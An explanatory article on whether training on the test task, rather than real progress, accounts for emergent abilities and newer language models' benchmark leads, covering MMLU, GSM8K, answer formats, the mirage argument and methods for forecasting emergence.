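# Training on the test task: does it explain away emergent abilities?

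## What are emergent abilities, and what is training on the test task?

Emergent abilities are abilities that large language models have and smaller ones lack, and that could not be predicted from the smaller models' scores. Training on the test task means using knowledge of how a model will be evaluated while training it, for instance by including practice questions like those on the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that models differ widely in how much of this training they have had, and that the difference accounts for much of the apparent sudden ability of large models and much of the apparent efficiency of new ones.

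### Sharp and unpredictable

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Their average error falls smoothly as they grow and train on more text, so developers can forecast it. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which performance stayed near the level of guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then their scores jumped. Google's LaMDA made a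 similar jump at 68 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, separate two properties in this definition. Sharpness means that an ability goes abruptly from absent to present, and unpredictability means that no one can tell beforehand at what scale this will happen. A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. Most of the practical worry is about unpredictability, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous capability without warning.

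Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might bring out the same ability in a smaller model, so they did not treat the threshold as fixed. Their view is compatible with the argument that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later made.

### Measuring the size of a training run

Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been tuned to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset.

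Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the main training run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the standard estimate

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 0.3 trillion tokens. Its compute is therefore 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (0.3 × 10¹²), or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

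Training compute is a better basis for comparing models than parameter count because it also reflects how much data each model was trained on. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and the later, much smaller Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so the two used similar amounts of compute, about 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Graphs of emergence usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, so each tenfold increase takes up the same distance.

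### MMLU and GSM8K

Most of the argument relies on two benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, MMLU. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with questions that students collected from practice exams and similar sources. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The three smaller GPT-3 models tested, of up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. Wei and colleagues later listed MMLU among their emergent abilities because models trained with around 10²² FLOPs scored at chance and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored well above it. Pythia 6.9B is at the bottom of this compute range, near 10²² FLOPs.

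The 2020 results also gave an early hint that accuracy depended on more than model size. Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%, ahead of a GPT-3 model about sixteen times its size. UnifiedQA builds on a different kind of base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Still, UnifiedQA scored well above chance at a size where GPT-3 scored near chance.

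*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics word problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to find the total. The solution takes two steps, 48 / 2 = 24 and then 48 + 24 = 72, while other problems take up to eight. Answers are graded only on the final number, and because there are no multiple-choice options, a model that guesses scores about zero.

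The way a model answers also affects its score. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained it to give the final number straight away, it solved 5.2%. A model can learn to write out the steps from examples in its training data.

### One question, two formats

Evaluators can put a question with fixed options to a model in two ways. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models, illustrate them with a school science question about the Earth's core. Reworded slightly, it looks like this:

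| | Multiple-choice format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Which material makes up most of the Earth's core? A. basalt B. iron C. magma D. quartz. Answer: | Which material makes up most of the Earth's core? Answer: |
| Continuations the evaluator compares | "A", "B", "C", "D" | "basalt", "iron", "magma", "quartz" |
| Correct if the most likely one is | "B" | "iron" |

In the cloze format, the evaluator usually corrects for length, because a long answer is less probable than a short one merely because it has more tokens. The format also fails on questions with an option such as "none of the above". The multiple-choice format avoids both problems, but it requires the model to connect the right answer with its letter, which is an unusual task for a model that has only learned to continue text. A small base model may rate "iron" as the most likely continuation for a question about the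 core and still choose among the letters at random.

The choice of format can change a score substantially. Gu and colleagues found two published results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions: 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% in the multiple-choice format. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats across 22 more recent models. The average MMLU score was 63.6% with multiple-choice and 40.1% with cloze. The order reversed on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene, with 34.4% for multiple-choice and 70.8% for cloze, so neither format is easier on every benchmark. Some developers, including those of the open OLMo 2 models, now run both formats and keep the better score for each model (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

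MMLU normally uses the lettered version. A score near 25% can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge, or that it cannot handle the format.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues argued instead that the models improve gradually, and that the way researchers score them makes the improvement look abrupt.

They reason that if the error per token falls smoothly with scale, the probability p of getting any one token right rises smoothly. Suppose the answer to an addition problem is five tokens long and the evaluator gives credit only when all five are correct. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p⁵.

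| Probability that one token is right | Probability that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 30 percentage points to the middle column, and raising it half as much again, from 0.80 to 0.95, adds about 45. At p = 0.3, the model gets about one answer in 400 right, so it will most likely score zero on a test with a hundred questions. Plotted against scale, the middle column looks like an ability that appears suddenly. The right-hand column comes from the same models and the same answers, but it falls in proportion to the error on each token.

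The independence assumption is false, as the three researchers acknowledge, but the approximation predicted what they then observed. On two arithmetic tasks, GPT-3's sharp jump became a steady improvement when they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers. Testing on more problems showed that even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise.

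The p⁵ calculation does not apply to multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single choice. Wei and colleagues had already considered the point about exact match and judged it incomplete because many emergent abilities appear on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading distorts results in another way, by imposing a threshold. On a question with two options, a model gets no credit if it gives the right one a probability of 0.49 and full credit if it gives it 0.51.

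For such tests they recommend the Brier score, which measures the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. With two options, the score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option, and lower is better. The model at 0.49 scores 0.260 and the model at 0.51 scores 0.240, so a small improvement in the model produces a small change in the score. When the three researchers rescored LaMDA's answers this way, its emergent abilities disappeared on the BIG-Bench tasks they examined.

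The threshold explanation seems weaker than the one for arithmetic. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so if different questions cross the threshold at different scales, the score will still rise gradually. It will jump only if many questions cross at about the same scale, and the metric alone does not explain why they would.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, that the mirage was due solely to the choice of metric. The published paper is more cautious, presenting some previously claimed emergent abilities as likely mirages and leaving open the possibility that language models have real ones.

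### Practice without the answers

The mirage argument concerns how existing models are scored. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examine what the models were trained on. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation task during training, short of using the test questions themselves.

That last condition separates training on the test task from data contamination, in which the training data contains actual test questions or answers. Contamination is a recognised fault, but outsiders can rarely check for it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 30 models and found that only 9 came with public information on the overlap between training and test data. Contamination is like a student seeing the exam paper in advance, whereas training on the test task is like working through a book of similar exercises.

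Alibaba's first Qwen models show how a developer can train on the test task while guarding against training on the test data. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes adding instruction data, meaning examples of tasks with good responses, to the pretraining text to improve performance. The developers then removed every instruction sample that shared a run of 13 tokens with the test sets they used. This filter targets copied questions but still lets the model practice the tasks. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo also put instruction data into pretraining.

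Other developers rewrite existing material. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) describes restructuring several datasets into fixed forms for question answering, summarisation and similar tasks, and combining them with instruction data. The result made up about 1% of the 2 trillion training tokens, or about 20 billion tokens, which is far more than any benchmark contains.

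The least visible practice is choosing the mixture of training data by benchmark score, without adding any exercises. Developers train small models on different mixtures of web pages, books and code, and use the best-scoring mixture for the large model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. If a mixture scores best because it contains more quiz-like text, the large model gets more quiz practice without anyone having planned it. Bellagente and colleagues, who also compared mixtures on benchmarks, warn that tuning the proportions this way risks overfitting to particular tasks. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later, finer-grained version, in which developers used small proxy models to tune the mixture at the level of individual training examples.

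*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Meta's engineers added the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, to the last phase of pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model's results on the matching validation questions rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively. For the models they released, the engineers left benchmark training sets out of that phase to keep the evaluation meaningful. Llama 3 still falls under the definition of training on the test task because of how Meta chose the rest of its data, which shows how broad the definition is.

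Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than cheating. It is acceptable because people want models that answer questions and reason, while pretraining only teaches them to continue text, and closing that gap is ordinary engineering. It is unavoidable because competing developers benefit from preparing their models for the test, and nobody can reliably detect what a model has seen. The researchers compare the practice to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The analogy works better for fairness than for measurement, because a race only has to produce a winner, while people read a benchmark score as evidence of what a model can do elsewhere.

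Even when every developer follows the rules, training on the test task can distort comparisons between models if some do more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues claim that newer models outscore older ones of equal pretraining compute, by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, mainly because they have trained more on the test task. If so, the gap should close once every model gets the same training on the task. They also claim that the scale at which an ability emerges depends on how much a model has trained on the task. They apply this to the jump on MMLU, which persists in their data under the Brier score. If they are right, much smaller models should rise above chance with enough training on the task, and their scores should begin to predict those of larger models.

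## Are newer models better, or only better prepared for the test?

Newer models often score higher simply because developers use more compute to train them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know whether newer models also perform better with the same amount of pretraining compute. They compared older and newer models at equal compute, first as released and then after identical training on the test task.

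### The gap at equal compute

The sample consists of 56 base models, ranging in size from Pythia 70M to Llama 2 70B. A model qualified if Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models listed it as pretrained, its technical report did not mention fine-tuning, and its number of training tokens was public. The researchers split the sample at November 2023 because technical reports began around then to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. The newest models date from June 2024, so the results cover only open models released by then, not the much stronger systems that came later.

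To compare models at equal compute, they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the model's accuracy on the benchmark |
| C | its pretraining compute in FLOPs |
| c_e | the point of emergence, on the same logarithmic scale as log C |
| α | how fast accuracy rises with log C beyond that point |
| N | 1 for a model from after November 2023, 0 for an older one |
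| θ | the average lead of newer models at equal compute |
| r | the accuracy of guessing: 0.25 on MMLU, about 0 on GSM8K |
| ε | whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

The max term keeps the compute part of the equation at zero until a model passes the point of emergence. If emergence on MMLU came at 10²² FLOPs and each further tenfold increase in compute added 0.20, the equation would predict 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 for an older model with 10²³ FLOPs and 0.45 + θ for a newer one. The equation adds the same θ at every scale, so θ is an average, and the newer models' lead may be larger at some scales than at others.

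In direct evaluation, where each model is tested as released, θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K, or 7.3 and 19.1 percentage points. Both estimates were statistically significant. The researchers grouped models by family in the significance test because models in the same family share data and methods, so they are not independent observations.

### The same practice for every model

The researchers then gave every model the same task-relevant training before comparing scores, a method this article calls train-before-test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they combined two collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens). Each model went through the material three times. For a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the multiple-choice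 questions add less than 0.005% to its training and the mathematics problems only about 0.03%.

The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant. Newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had much of this practice. Older models gained far more, and some rose more than ten points from chance level.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much newer models had raised the best score available at each level of compute. The improvement was about six times smaller after train-before-test, but it did not disappear. Newer models can also need less compute to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute but has almost nine times as many parameters to run for every token.

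### Recreating the gap on purpose

The equal scores fit the researchers' explanation, but the developers of the newer models changed many things at once. For a controlled test, the researchers used only the older models. They compared these models as released with copies trained once on the practice material. They made no copies of models trained with less than 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the compute used for the smallest newer model.

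The copies trained on the test task led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. The researchers had expected a larger lead because every copy had this training, while some newer models may not have. When they trained both groups further on the same material, the copies' lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

They also checked how closely the older models resembled the newer ones after extra training on the task. They trained a classifier, a small statistical model, to sort models into old and new from their compute and accuracy alone. Before the older models had the extra training, the classifier was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, where guessing gives 50%. After the older models were trained on 64,000 examples, it fell to 52.2% and 52.5%. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier was not very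 good at separating the two groups even before the extra training.

These experiments show that training on the test task can produce a gap as large as the one observed, and that more of this training removes a gap created this way. They can't show that the real newer models got their lead this way. A better architecture or better training text could in principle produce a similar lead in direct evaluation. But that lead should remain after all the models are trained on the test task, and the newer models' lead mostly disappeared.

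### Separating two causes

The researchers set out this reasoning as a causal model. A model's date can affect its accuracy directly, through any real improvement in method, or indirectly, because newer models have trained more on the test task. Call the amount of such training T. Nobody can observe T, but the causal model assumes that

T = f(C) + φN + δ

A = g(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

Here f and g describe the influence of compute, φ is the extra task training that newer models receive, γ is the accuracy gained per unit of task training, and ψ is the direct effect of being newer. η is a constant, and δ and ε are noise.

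Train-before-test is supposed to set T to the same value t for every model. The term γT then becomes γt for all of them, so any lead that newer models still have at equal compute must be ψ. Accuracy before practice minus accuracy after it is γ(T − t) plus noise, since ψ cancels out. Newer models differ from older ones in this quantity by γφ, the indirect effect.

| Effect of being newer, in points (standard error) | MMLU | GSM8K |
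|---|---|---|
| Direct (ψ) | −0.4 (0.9) | 0.0 (3.2) |
| Through task training (γφ) | 7.1 (1.8) | 16.8 (3.2) |

The direct effects are not significant, but they may not be zero. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from roughly −2.2 to +1.4 points on MMLU, which rules out all but a small real improvement. On GSM8K it runs from about −6 to +6, and 6 points would be almost a third of the original gap. It is fair to conclude from both results that task training explains most of the gap, but the GSM8K data are too imprecise to show that it explains all of it.

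The analysis also depends on two assumptions. One is that the benefit of task training saturates, meaning that after enough practice, more makes no difference. If every hour of practice instead added the same number of points, newer models would keep their advantage from earlier practice even after all models received the same extra hours. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the older models did catch up, which suggests that the practice was sufficient. This is somewhat circular, because they assume saturation when they interpret the catching up. The small gains of the newer models are better evidence, since they suggest that those models were already near the point where practice stops helping.

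The other assumption is that fine-tuning a finished model resembles mixing task material into pretraining. The classifier result offers some support for this, but only for the models' scores. Other researchers have since tested the effect of pretraining data more directly.

### Does practice during pretraining work the same way?

The closest test comes from the Chinese video company Bilibili. Its *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with 1.9 billion parameters, both trained on 2.8 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The developers added instruction data to the last phase of pretraining for one model and filtered such data out for the other.

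| | Without instruction data | With instruction data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.2 | 52.5 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K | 12.6 | 28.2 | 15.6 |

The differences are close to the 7 and 19 points that separate older from newer models. This is only one pair of models, but the comparison is much cleaner than one between models from different developers, because compute, architecture and the rest of the training recipe are the same.

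Choosing ordinary web documents to suit a benchmark can have a similar effect. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to a benchmark's training questions and pretrained models on the top tenth. In one comparison, every model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, and only the benchmark used to select the documents differed. On MMLU, the model trained on documents resembling MMLU questions scored 53.0%, while the one trained on documents resembling PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, scored 27.0%, barely above guessing.

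When the researchers targeted ten standard benchmarks together, their models matched strong existing selection methods on those benchmarks with 35–55% of the compute, making them look about twice as efficient. On 39 other benchmarks, however, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 1.4 trillion tokens averaged 44.2, while the same model trained on text from an existing general-purpose filter averaged 46.3. Part of the apparent efficiency was therefore specific to the targeted tests. Leaked questions do not explain it, because removing overlapping text from one of the two document collections hardly changed the results.

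The study supports the idea that exposure during pretraining can raise a benchmark score substantially, but the selected web documents contain facts as well as example quiz questions, which makes this result harder to interpret. The model with MMLU-like data scored 25.3% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the model with PIQA-like data scored 17.3%. The first model had probably learned more facts, and brief training on multiple-choice questions would be unlikely to teach the second model the facts it lacked. The study did not test whether the advantages lasted through later training.

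In three other studies, an advantage from pretraining did last:

- Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens, either with or without a 20% share of worked reasoning problems. They then fine-tuned all the models on such problems. The models that had seen them early kept their lead, which reached 19% on the hardest benchmarks after a final stage of reinforcement learning.
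- In *DAiSy* (2026), models with 720 million parameters learned from text that an algorithm had selected for its usefulness. They stayed 2.0 to 4.8% ahead of models trained on unselected text after each of five rounds of instruction tuning, when the test used the same chat format as the tuning.
- *It's All Training* (2026) compares a 600-million-parameter model pretrained on synthetic text with two models pretrained on Wikipedia or educational documents. The latter two then received conversations and about 40,000 questions from the same MMLU practice set that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. They still trailed by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

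The amount of exposure may explain much of the contrast. Akter and colleagues put around 200 billion tokens of reasoning material into pretraining, over 300 times the amount of mathematics practice the older models received. The models in *It's All Training* are also very small. By the usual estimate, the two weaker ones used about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of training compute, less than a tenth of what the smallest newer model in the main experiment used.

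The second assumption therefore holds for some kinds of exposure and fails for others. Because fine-tuning often leaves differences from pretraining in place, the near-disappearance of the gap on MMLU and GSM8K suggests that brief practice can supply most of what gave the newer models their lead. If fine-tuning erased every such difference, we could not tell from equal scores where the original gap came from. A gap that survives train-before-test is weaker evidence of a real improvement, because it might instead come from task training so extensive that a few hundred million tokens of fine-tuning cannot match it.

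### Settings, dates and ceilings

The fine-tuning settings might have favoured the older models. At the standard learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model), Qwen 2 and four other newer models got worse, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered the rate for those models. They then tried five learning rates on the MMLU material and gave each newer model whichever produced its best score, while the older models kept their original settings. The newer models went from half a point behind to half a point ahead, but the difference was still not significant. This answers the objection for MMLU, but the researchers did not run this search for GSM8K.

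The choice of November 2023 could also have been lucky, so the researchers tried earlier and later dates. Separately, they divided the models by language, comparing those trained on both English and Chinese with those trained mainly on English. This split puts several older families, such as Baichuan and InternLM, in the higher-scoring group, and several newer ones, such as Gemma and Llama 3, in the lower-scoring group. They also repeated the original comparison on 36 chat and instruction-tuned models. The table gives each gap in points, before and after train-before-test.

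| Comparison | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, November 2023 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Base models, September 2023 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Base models, January 2024 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| Base models, by language | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Chat models, November 2023 | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The pattern does not depend on the exact date. The language split suggests that date is only a rough stand-in for differences in training data, as the researchers' explanation implies. The initial gap is a little smaller among chat models, perhaps because instruction tuning usually includes some benchmark-like material. The researchers think chat models still show a gap because developers of early ones, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, aimed more to please users than to score well on benchmarks.

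Scores after practice still rise steadily with compute, which is evidence against a third worry, that intensive practice pushes every model towards a maximum score and hides real differences. If it did, large models would bunch together at the top. The fitted equation also describes the scores better after practice than before, with the share of variation it accounts for rising from 94.3% to 98.9% on MMLU and from 90.1% to 95.8% on GSM8K. Since practice left the advantage of extra compute visible, it should also have left any large advantage from better methods visible.

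### Five harder benchmarks

The researchers then tested the same models on five benchmarks from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, without preparing any new practice material. They used the models given multiple-choice practice for four of the benchmarks and those given mathematics practice for the fifth.

| Benchmark | Content | Gap before | Gap after | Significant after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
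| GPQA | difficult science questions | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
| BBH | hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MMLU Pro | harder MMLU with ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest problems in MATH | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |

The gaps look small next to those on MMLU and GSM8K partly because these tests are hard for all the models. Only about 10 points separate the best model from the worst on GPQA, so a 1.4-point lead there is about as large as the 7.3-point lead on MMLU, relative to the range of scores on each test.

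GPQA is also useful because its creators restrict access to the questions, which makes it less likely that models have memorised them. Newer models still scored higher on it, but their lead almost vanished after the models were trained on other questions. Their lead on MMLU also disappears when the evaluator stops listing the answer options. Together, these results are good evidence that leaked test questions are not the main cause of the newer models' lead.

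Training on the test task explains only part of the gap on the other three benchmarks. The gap shrank by 40% on BBH, by a third on MMLU Pro and by 19% on MATH Level 5. (The paper's text swaps the last two percentages, but the plotted gaps imply this order.) Statistical significance is a poor guide to which of the remaining gaps matters most. The 1.3 points left on MATH Level 5 are significant while the 1.5 points left on BBH are not, because BBH scores are noisier.

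Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice material did not match these tests well enough. MATH Level 5 is full of formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that appears much less often in the mathematics practice examples. Most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so the models had hardly ever practised answering with the letters after D, which MMLU Pro also requires.

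They tested this idea on MMLU Pro by randomly deleting six of the nine wrong options from each question. In direct evaluation, the newer models led by 4.9 points, more than on the original version. After practice they led by 1.6, which was no longer significant. Practice thus removed about two-thirds of the gap, compared with only one-third on the original version, so the format mismatch seems to explain a good part of the lead that remained there. The researchers did not run an equivalent test on MATH Level 5, for instance with practice problems written in LaTeX. The remaining lead on that benchmark could reflect unfamiliar notation, heavier mathematical training than the fine-tuning could match, or a real improvement in solving hard problems.

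## Do sudden jumps disappear when every model is trained on the task?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that when every model gets the same training on the task, scores begin to rise above chance in much smaller models. More training on the task further lowers the model size at which this rise begins.

### The threshold moves

This experiment used only the older models. They were fine-tuned on the same practice material as before and tested at intervals, and the point of emergence was estimated each time. On MMLU, the released models began to beat chance at about 10²² FLOPs, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the scale of Pythia 410M, a threshold about 17 times lower. The results on GSM8K were similar.

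The researchers also fitted a straight line, with no flat stretch at the start, to accuracy against the logarithm of compute. The line accounted for 63% of the variation in MMLU scores (R² = 0.63) before the models were trained on the task, and 95% after they were trained on 64,000 examples. A developer who has only small models can use such a line to estimate how a larger one would score after the same training, but can't do so when the small models all score at chance.

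A good straight line does not mean that the threshold has gone, because guessing still yields 25%. Suppose that, after practice, models score 45% at 10²² FLOPs and lose 10 points with every tenfold cut in compute:

| Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | 10²² | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the line | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Accuracy to expect in practice | 45% | 35% | 25% | 25% |

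The line meets chance at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and all models trained with less compute score at chance. In the real data, too, the new threshold of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is higher than the training compute of the smallest model in the sample, Pythia 70M, which used about 1.3 × 10²⁰.

The abstract of the paper's first version, from July 2024, said that emergent behaviour would "largely vanish" after the adjustment. The final version, from April 2025, says that reported instances "disappear gradually" as models train on the task. The later wording is more accurate, but "move to smaller models" would describe the experimental results even better.

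Training on the task does make abilities more predictable, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this largely removes what is ominous about emergence. But it only helps with abilities that someone has thought to test and has training examples for, so a dangerous capability that nobody had looked for could still come as a surprise.

### Listing the options produces a jump

The researchers then changed the format of the questions to find out what the small models lacked. Evaluators normally run ARC and HellaSwag in the cloze format, unlike MMLU. Switching the formats switched the results:

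| Benchmark and format | How scores change with compute | Newer models' lead at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | no jump | small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple-choice | jump | large, similar to MMLU |
| MMLU, multiple-choice | jump | large |
| MMLU, cloze | smoother rise | small, not significant |

The models and the questions were the same in both formats, so the jump on ARC and HellaSwag can't come from a sudden gain in knowledge. It seems to come from learning to answer with a letter. Small models are bad at this and tend to pick "A" whatever the question. When all the models were trained on the MMLU training material, the newer models also lost their lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. HellaSwag's short scenes have little to do with exam questions, so the models had probably learned something about the multiple-choice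 format in general.

These results also count against the argument that emergence is a mirage produced by the metric. The researchers repeated the analysis with the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended. They still saw sharp improvements between 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs on MMLU and on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so the metric alone can't explain these jumps.

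Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a jump on MMLU with the Brier score too, but they point out that this score can improve without a model knowing more answers. On a four-option question, the score is the sum of the squared errors on all the options. A model that is always certain of "A" scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, half the error of the first, though neither knows any answers. A smooth improvement towards 0.75 may therefore only mean that models are becoming less confident in their guesses.

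The difference between formats also appears while a single model is training. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B on 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France. They asked about each fact in six formats, and counted a format as learned once the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in that format. The model could complete a plain sentence ("The capital city of France is") after 70,000 training steps, but it needed 99,000 to pick the correct answer from numbered options and 868,000 to pick the option that was *not* correct. A test with only numbered options after 80,000 steps would have underestimated how many of the facts the model could retrieve.

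In 48% of the testable cases in the same study, the model could already retrieve a fact in one format but failed on it in a second, even though it could handle the second format in general. This suggests that the formats don't simply draw on one shared store of knowledge. Learning to answer with letters may therefore bring out only some of the facts a model can complete.

### Predicting a jump in advance

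If fine-tuning shifts the threshold in a regular way, researchers can use small models to predict where larger ones will start to succeed without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured progress by pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a lower loss means a more capable model.

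Fine-tuned models still went through a flat stretch followed by a rise, but the rise began in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. The researchers described the shift with the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C,

where E is the loss at which the rise begins after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the data. To predict when models will succeed without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

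The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which still performed at chance, and used the two larger models to check the predictions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later checkpoints to find how early they could have made a successful prediction.

| Benchmark | Compute at emergence, relative to the best model needed for the prediction |
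|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The method is useful but can't yet predict very far ahead. One GSM8K prediction failed, although an earlier one from weaker models had succeeded. The researchers contrast their fourfold range with OpenAI's thousandfold range for abilities that had already emerged. They made one forecast beyond the models they had, for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely emerge at about 325 billion parameters, but couldn't check this because Llama 2 stops at 70 billion.

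Later researchers have questioned whether loss measures progress well enough. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training one copy of Llama 2 7B only on Basque text and another on a mixture with 20% English. The two copies predicted Basque text almost equally well, but the score of the one trained with English jumped by eight points on a set of tests, while the other's never rose sharply. A forecast based on loss may therefore fail when the training data change. Snell and colleagues also warn that their own predictions may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

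Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, takes another approach, forecasting an ability without fine-tuning by checking a model during training for internal changes known to precede that ability. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 training runs in one new setting and in 9 of 10 in another. In a test where the ability could not develop, the simplest warning sign gave a false alarm in all 10 runs, but a rule that combined it with other evidence gave none. So far the method covers only small models and abilities whose inner workings researchers already understand.

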